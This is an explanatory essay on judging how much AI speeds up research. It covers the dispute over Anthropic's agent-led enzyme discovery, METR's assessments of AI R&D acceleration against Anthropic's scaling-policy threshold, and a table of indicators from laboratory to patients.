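Even when progress clearly speeds up, researchers have to work out how much of the speedup AI caused. The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery shows how difficult that is for a single result.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its agents had found reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in viruses that infect bacteria. By the company's account, its biologists asked Claude to look for interesting new ones, and 950 agents searched for 21 hours and found 3,500 candidates, which they narrowed to 20. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme and reported it to the scientists. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Anthropic said this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

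Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had first come across them in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing included them. The group had not yet published its work, but it had used Claude regularly for about three years, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about the enzymes with it. He feared that Anthropic had used this material to train later models, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

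Anthropic replied that it knew of no published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that the company had taken his work. He now thought it more likely that the search had involved more human direction and prior knowledge than the announcement suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the report's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

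Outside evidence supports Mestre's claim that he knew about the enzymes. The *New York Times* reviewed his messages and figures, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said many people in the field knew about these systems. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how independently the agents worked, because the company's report did not include the exact prompts.

An outside group could test part of the dispute by repeating the search with another company's model, which would not have seen Mestre's conversations with Claude. If that model also picked out the enzymes, his uploads were probably not necessary for the discovery. The test would be imperfect because the model might have learned about the enzymes from the patent filing.

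The discovery's effect on the pace of research depends mostly on how much later it would have come without AI. Mestre's group had already drafted a paper, so the agents probably brought publication forward by months rather than decades, even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate. An AI system could make many such discoveries and hardly change the pace of biology if other people were about to publish them. Still, 21 hours is very fast, and the same method might find systems that nobody is studying. The discovery does not count as a new technique until biologists learn what these enzymes do.

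Researchers can't investigate every discovery in this detail, but they could compare groups of laboratories. Suppose a funder can afford robots and AI for 50 of 100 similar laboratories and picks the 50 by lottery. If those laboratories confirm many more new findings than the other 50 over the next five years, the tools are very likely the reason. Without the lottery, the comparison would show only a correlation, like the study of AlphaFold's users.

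### A threshold set in advance

Many of these arguments would be easier to settle if people chose the measure, the baseline and the size of the break before seeing the results. Anthropic has done something like this for AI research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the dangers of its models. One threshold in the policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic compares the pace of progress with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such contributions. Two further conditions are that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

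The requirement that AI be a cause matters because progress on Epoch's index almost doubled in 2024, when AI was doing little research. A doubling alone would therefore be poor evidence that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The rule also concerns the pace of progress rather than staff productivity, so it avoids the problem with the 12-fold estimates.

As of September 2026, Anthropic had not declared the threshold met. According to thezvi (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than twofold in its August risk report and at least 1.5-fold in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's assessment.

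METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing researchers for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen by about 15 points a year between March 2024 and October 2025, and by about 29 points a year since then, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, though other factors had probably mattered in late 2025.

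A range of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. The estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. That lower figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has been catching up, but it may be too low if the rivals' earlier models had been tuned to do well on these tests.

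METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

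On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to its filing to investors, which Zinner quotes, the company based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" a doubling. This is sensible for a safety rule, since test results trail the research behind them and Anthropic admits that it has previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But a forecast of a doubling is not evidence that a break has occurred, as an observed doubling would be.

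Outsiders can't check the forecast either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the causes of the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He also said AI is speeding up the company's research, but it's hard to say exactly how much.

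All three kinds of break could explain the observed acceleration. One unusually large training run may have caused a jump, with a smaller speed-up underneath it. Progress may have settled at a new rate, about twice the old one. Or growth may be reinforcing itself. Globaia reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect 2027 to bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate if the present pace holds, but four or five years' worth in their model of a feedback loop. Another year of data should therefore make the last two cases much easier to tell apart, provided that Anthropic or METR publishes it.

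Biologists could write a similar rule for their own field. They might count new laboratory techniques that at least three independent groups have used successfully, and use the average rate from 2015 to 2024 as the baseline. They could then declare a break if the rate stayed above twice the baseline for five years and a comparison between laboratories showed that AI or robots were a major cause. Amodei's forecast would be much easier to test against such a rule than against a deadline that starts when powerful AI arrives.

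### What to look for, and when

Even a large break in the laboratory would take years to reach patients, and until then it would be hard to tell whether its benefits were blocked or merely late. The table suggests how long to wait for each measure to respond and what it should then show. The waiting times are rough estimates, based partly on the roughly seven years that drugs spend in development. "Blocked gains" means that laboratories speed up greatly but a later step limits the benefits.

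| Measure | Lag after the tools improve | If a break reaches patients | If gains are blocked | If the old trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Early* | | | | |
| Experiments per dollar | Up to 2 years | Grows much faster for years | Grows much faster for years | Grows at about the old rate |
| Cycle time, from design to result | 1 to 3 years | Falls several-fold in ordinary laboratories | Falls for automated steps, much less for whole projects | Falls slowly |
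| *Middle* | | | | |
| Independently confirmed new techniques | 2 to 5 years | Several times as many a year | Many claims, few more confirmed | About as many as now, or slow growth |
| Success in Phase II trials | 4 to 7 years | Rises clearly and stays high | Little change | Little change |
| *Late* | | | | |
| New drugs approved per year | 8 to 12 years | Climbs far above 50 and keeps rising | Stays near its trend while untested candidates pile up | Stays near its trend |
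| Deaths from major diseases | 10 to 20 years | Fall several times faster | Fall at about the old rate | Fall at about the old rate |

Experiments per dollar can't confirm Amodei's forecast on their own, because they could rise even if the gains never reached patients. Death rates would be the same whether the gains were blocked before reaching patients or had never happened. To tell all three cases apart, researchers have to follow the same technologies from the laboratory to the clinic and see where the acceleration stops. If experiments per dollar rose sharply in 2027 but Phase II success rates hadn't changed by 2034, the obstacle would probably lie between the laboratory and the first tests of whether a drug works.

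Success rates might not rise even if the tools improve, because companies might use them to attempt harder diseases. Researchers would also need Phase II results for about 80 AI-designed drugs to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 45%. National death rates are much less noisy, so a large change would be clear within a few years, but changes in them are the hardest to attribute to a cause. Deaths may already be falling for other reasons when a new medicine arrives, as syphilis deaths were before penicillin.
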